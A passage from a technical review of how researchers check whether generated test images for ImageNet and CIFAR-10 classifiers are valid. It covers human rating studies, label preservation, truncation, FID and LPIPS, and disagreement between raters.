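Both validators accepted all 80 pictures, including the six that people agreed were invalid. Riccio and Tonella report that the validators averaged 87% accuracy on ImageNet, but a validator that accepts everything is right whenever the picture is valid. The 87% therefore reflects how often the generators produced valid pictures and gives no evidence that the validators can detect invalid ones.

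According to the researchers, ImageNet is too varied for this approach. A VAE trained on it learns so many textures and edges that it can reconstruct almost anything, including pictures that people said showed no real object. DAIV used celebrity portraits as its outside images, and the VAE reconstructed many of those well too, so no threshold cleanly separated them from ImageNet's photographs.

With 20 pictures per method, the differences between DeepXplore, DLFuzz and Dunn and colleagues' method could easily be chance. DeepXplore's 17 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from 62% to 97%. Sinvad is clearly worse. The version of Sinvad in this study used BigGAN, as did Dunn and colleagues' method, so the image generator alone can't explain the difference between those two. Riccio and Tonella suspect that Sinvad does badly because, unlike Dunn and colleagues' method, it doesn't keep BigGAN's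 internal values within the range seen in training.

### Pizzas and teddy bears

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* included a human study that covered more ImageNet pictures and a second class. The paper applied GIFTbench's evolutionary search to a VAE, BigGAN and Stable Diffusion, starting with 100 pictures per class from each generator and using VGG19 as the classifier. Across all its datasets, 364 people took part, again with two judging each picture. For ImageNet, they could choose the intended class, any of the eight classes VGG19 had predicted most often, another object, or no object.

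The researchers used two starting sizes for the random changes. These are the results for the smaller one:

| Class | Generator | Failing cases | Valid | Valid and label kept | Share of failing cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | VAE | 25 | 23 | 21 | 84% |
| Pizza | GAN | 87 | 77 | 36 | 41% |
| Pizza | Diffusion | 71 | 70 | 65 | 92% |
| Teddy bear | VAE | 14 | 11 | 9 | 64% |
| Teddy bear | GAN | 85 | 63 | 23 | 27% |
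| Teddy bear | Diffusion | 86 | 79 | 39 | 45% |

The last column, calculated from the study's counts, gives the share of failing cases that are fair tests, which varies widely by class. Nearly all of Stable Diffusion's pizza images still showed pizza, but about half of its valid teddy bear images no longer showed teddy bears. A validity check on pizzas alone is therefore weak evidence about ImageNet's other 999 classes, especially the 120 dog breeds, where a small change to an ear or coat may change the correct label.

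The VAE's high percentages are misleading if a tester needs many tests. It started from reconstructions of real photographs, and VGG19 recognised only 14 of the 100 teddy bears and 25 of the 100 pizzas. From 100 attempts, the VAE produced 9 fair teddy bear tests and the diffusion model produced 39.

Larger random changes didn't clearly make the pictures worse. When the starting size of the changes was ten times as large, the share of Stable Diffusion pictures that were fair tests fell from 92% to 86% for pizzas and rose from 45% to 53% for teddy bears. The search also needed far fewer rounds. One possible reason the pictures weren't clearly worse is that a search with tiny changes runs for longer and may end up just as far from where it started.

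The GAN results also show that whether an image keeps its label depends heavily on the search. Riccio and Tonella's assessors still saw a pizza in all 20 BigGAN images made by Dunn and colleagues' method, but only 36 of 77 valid BigGAN pizzas from GIFTbench's search kept their label. This gap is too wide to be due to chance. The two searches change different parts of the generator, and the assessors in the GIFTbench study had more wrong classes to choose from, which may have drawn some of them away from "pizza".

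### Why validity has to be measured among the failures

*DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested ImageNet classifiers with altered versions of real photographs. The program captions a photograph and has a language model suggest details that can change without changing the class, such as the colour of a bird. A diffusion model then draws the new scene, guided by the outlines in the original photograph. People judged 300 randomly chosen pictures and found that 99.7% still showed the original class. Among 100 pictures that ResNet18 had misclassified, the figure was only 82.7%.

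Some drop of this kind is almost unavoidable. If a picture meant to show a hen shows a cock instead, an accurate classifier will label it "cock", and the test will count this as a failure. Images that don't match their intended class are therefore more common among the failures, just as mislabelled photographs are more common among the images that every classifier gets wrong.

To see how strong the effect is, let v be the share of all generated pictures that are invalid, which here includes pictures that have lost their class. Let a be the classifier's failure rate on those and q its failure rate on valid pictures. The share of failures that are invalid is then

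va / (va + (1 − v)q).

Suppose that 2% of pictures are invalid, and that the classifier fails on 90% of those and on 5% of the valid ones. Out of 1,000 pictures, 20 are invalid and produce 18 failures, while the other 980 produce 49. So 18 of the 67 failures, or 27%, come from invalid pictures, even though only 2% of the pictures are invalid.

The problem gets worse as classifiers improve. If the failure rate on valid pictures falls from 5% to 1%, those 980 pictures produce only about 10 failures, and 65% of all failures are unfair. A generator good enough for testing an older classifier may therefore be useless for a strong one. This effect doesn't show up in the share of randomly chosen pictures that are valid.

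However, this effect can't explain all of DILLEMA's drop. ResNet18 failed on 53% of the generated pictures. If only one picture in 300 were invalid, then even if ResNet18 failed on every invalid picture, they would make up only 0.6% of the failures. For 17.3% of the failures to be invalid, at least 9% of all the pictures would have to be invalid, and the random sample should have contained about 28 invalid pictures instead of one. Baresi and colleagues used two types of question, so the people who judged the failures may have applied a stricter standard. The lower figure comes from the pictures that a tester would report as failures.

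Three ResNet classifiers failed on 47.0% of the pictures on average. Baresi and colleagues multiplied this by 82.7%, the share of checked failures that were valid, to estimate a genuine failure rate of 38.9%. The correction is sensible, but the estimate is probably still a little high because people checked only ResNet18's failures. The other two classifiers were more accurate, so invalid pictures probably made up a larger share of their failures.

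A second difficulty is that some genuine failures may have occurred because the classifier isn't used to generated pictures. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that it is unlikely to explain most failures because people recognised the pictures so consistently. However, people can also recognise a bird in a painting when a classifier might not. In DILLEMA, the original is a photograph and the altered version is a generated picture, so the style changes along with the bird's colour. Generating a picture from the unchanged caption as well would have separated the effect of style from that of colour. GAN searches and HyNeA already include this control, because the classifier has recognised a starting picture from the same generator.

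### Letting a program ask for help

Ghobari and colleagues tried to reduce the number of pictures that people have to check without leaving everything to a program. Their method, HiL-TV, compares each altered picture with its original in 13 ways, from simple pixel differences to differences in a neural network's features. It then works in a loop:

1. People label some of the pairs as valid or invalid, and a small classifier learns to predict the label from the 13 measurements.
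2. The program accepts every prediction whose confidence is above a chosen threshold.
3. People label a random batch of the pairs that remain, and the program retrains and tries again, until no pairs are left.

For the power-line pictures, this reached 96% accuracy with people labelling 19.5% of the pairs. For altered pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, people had to label 48.8% of the pairs to reach 96% accuracy and 82.1% to reach 99%.

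These accuracies treat every label from a person as correct. In the 96% result for CIFAR-10, the program was therefore right on about

(96 − 48.8) / (100 − 48.8) = 92%

of the pairs it decided itself. Accepting every pair without looking would have been right 81% of the time. That is a real improvement, but a small one for a method that still needs people to label half the pictures.

Ghobari and colleagues didn't test HiL-TV on ImageNet or on pictures chosen because the classifier under test failed on them. A validator that is 92% accurate on ordinary altered pictures could do much worse on failures, where invalid pictures are more common and probably harder to spot. HiL-TV could still help with failures if people label some of them to train it.

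### Keeping the generator close to what it knows

A tester can try to prevent invalid images instead of removing them afterwards. GIFTbench limits each number in the generator's input to the range seen in training, and its developers report that early experiments showed this was essential for validity.

Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied a stronger restriction, called truncation. They used StyleGAN, which draws a picture from a list of numbers w, and a search based on Mimicry. Truncation moves every list towards the average list w̄:

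w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

At ψ = 1 nothing changes, and at ψ = 0 every picture of a class would have the same list. Lower values of ψ make pictures more typical and usually cleaner.

Two people judged whether each of 25 failing cases per setting was a valid example of its class. They accepted 11 of the 25 handwritten digits with ψ = 1, but 20 with ψ = 0.6 and 17 with ψ = 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the number rose from 13 to 17 and then fell to 16. The improvement on digits is probably real, though 0.6 was the best of several settings tried. The improvement on CIFAR-10 could easily be due to chance.

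Truncation has a drawback for anyone looking for unknown failures, because it removes strange pictures whether they are strange because the generator failed or because the scene is rare. A school bus in snow is far from the average school bus, so pulling pictures towards the average makes the generator even less likely to draw one. At ψ = 0.6, the accepted digits differed from each other about a fifth less than without truncation.

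### FID and other measures of similarity

Weissl and colleagues checked whether FID, which compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones, could stand in for human ratings of realism. They ran HyNeA with nine different step sizes, made 20 ImageNet pictures with each, and had people rate them. The FID and human rankings agreed well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.82 (1 would mean identical rankings). They then used FID to choose step sizes for portraits and driving scenes, for which they had no human ratings.

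The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. If it was calculated from nine points, its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.96. FID also has to estimate how 2,048 features vary together, and 20 pictures are very few for that because they can differ from their average in at most 19 independent directions. Larger steps also damaged HyNeA's pictures more, so almost any measure of damage would have correlated with the human ratings to some extent.

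The result supports using FID to choose a step size for HyNeA, but not to compare pictures from different generators. FID still can't be used to judge single pictures or detect a lost label.

Mzoughi and colleagues used LPIPS, which compares individual pictures by measuring how differently a separate neural network responds to the original and the altered version. Sinvad's ImageNet pictures scored 0.94, while the other three generators scored between 0.22 and 0.44, so LPIPS did flag the black images. But a high score only means that a picture has changed a lot, as it also does when a bus is covered in snow. A tester looking for failures beyond tiny pixel changes wants such differences.

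### Why another classifier makes a poor judge

Using a second classifier to confirm what a generated picture shows can hide failures, because classifiers trained on similar photographs tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the classifier under test labels an orange minivan in a snowy forest as a snowplow. If the second classifier does the same, the tester will discard the picture because it no longer seems to show a minivan. The check thus removes the faults that many classifiers share, which may be the most important ones to find.

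Wiles and colleagues found that a second ResNet of the same design misclassified about 78% of the pictures that the first one got wrong, and that networks trained on much more data misclassified 39% to 53% of them. If the pictures were fair, using any of these networks to judge validity would have thrown out every genuine failure that the network itself misclassified.

Shared faults can also cause classifiers to accept bad pictures. If two classifiers both treat flowers as evidence of a bee, and a generator draws only the flower, they may agree that the picture shows a bee. The extreme case is using the tested classifier itself to check the pictures. Merabishvili and colleagues accept a picture for human review only if the tested classifier was confident about the picture's starting version. This excludes many badly drawn pictures, but also well-drawn ones that are hard for the classifier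 to recognize.

### Disagreement between raters

People are the best judges available, but they often disagree, and studies handle this in different ways. Riccio and Tonella drop an image if its two assessors disagree about validity. GIFTbench's developers calculate validity as a share of all failing cases, so cases the assessors disagree on lower the generator's validity score. Baresi and colleagues require at least four of five assessors to agree, while Dunn and colleagues accept the majority view of five. Merabishvili and colleagues have their two assessors discuss each disagreement until they reach a decision.

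How a study treats images that divide its assessors can greatly change the result. Of the 20 ImageNet pizza images Sinvad generated, six were valid, four were invalid and ten divided the assessors. Validity is 60% if those ten are dropped, 30% if they count as invalid and 80% if they count as valid. Dropping them removes the most doubtful images, so it probably makes a generator look better than it is. Riccio and Tonella's validity figures are therefore not directly comparable with those from GIFTbench's developers.

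Kappa, the agreement score that Weissl and colleagues reported for HyNeA's raters, has the form

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is how often raters agree and p_e is how often they would agree by chance. Ghobari and colleagues' two raters, who had written criteria and about three hours of training, disagreed on about 13% of the power-line pictures. Their kappa was 0.69, which implies that they would have agreed about 58% of the time by chance. The untrained raters of HyNeA's pictures had a kappa of only 0.34. A low kappa may mean careless raters or ambiguous pictures, and we can't tell which from kappa alone.

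Even the trained raters couldn't tell whether a crack in an insulator was still there after snow was added to the picture, so experts from the company had to review every picture the raters had approved. ImageNet poses the same difficulty with rare snakes and similar dog breeds. An ordinary online worker who answers "yes" for a rare snake may only mean that the picture shows some kind of snake.

### What raters can answer and what they know

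An "unsure" option helps separate ambiguous pictures from clear ones. Without it, unsure raters have to guess, and their guesses will sometimes agree. Weissl and colleagues offered the option and apparently counted "unsure" as half a "yes". Under Riccio and Tonella's definition, which requires a confident label, it should count as a "no". This change would lower HyNeA's label preservation only from 79% to 77.5%, but it would matter more for a generator that produces many ambiguous pictures.

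Naming the class in the question can also influence people, who may then see a hen in a picture they would otherwise have called a cock. Having assessors choose from a list of classes, as Riccio and Tonella and GIFTbench's developers did, avoids some of this. Including the classifier's answer in the list can also reveal that the classifier was right.

Blinding means hiding information that could influence a rater. Merabishvili and colleagues hid which technique had made each picture and what the classifier had predicted, but raters still saw the intended class. Hiding the technique matters most when researchers compare their own method with somebody else's. Ghobari and colleagues showed each altered picture beside its original. Raters need the original to see whether a change makes sense, but they can also infer from it what the altered picture is supposed to show.

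A tester could also mix the failing cases with generated pictures that the classifier got right and with real photographs, so that raters couldn't assume every picture had something wrong with it. Comparing the failing cases with the other generated pictures would show how much more common bad pictures are among the failures. The photographs would show how well the raters do on ordinary images, where their score should still be below 100% because some of ImageNet's validation labels are wrong.
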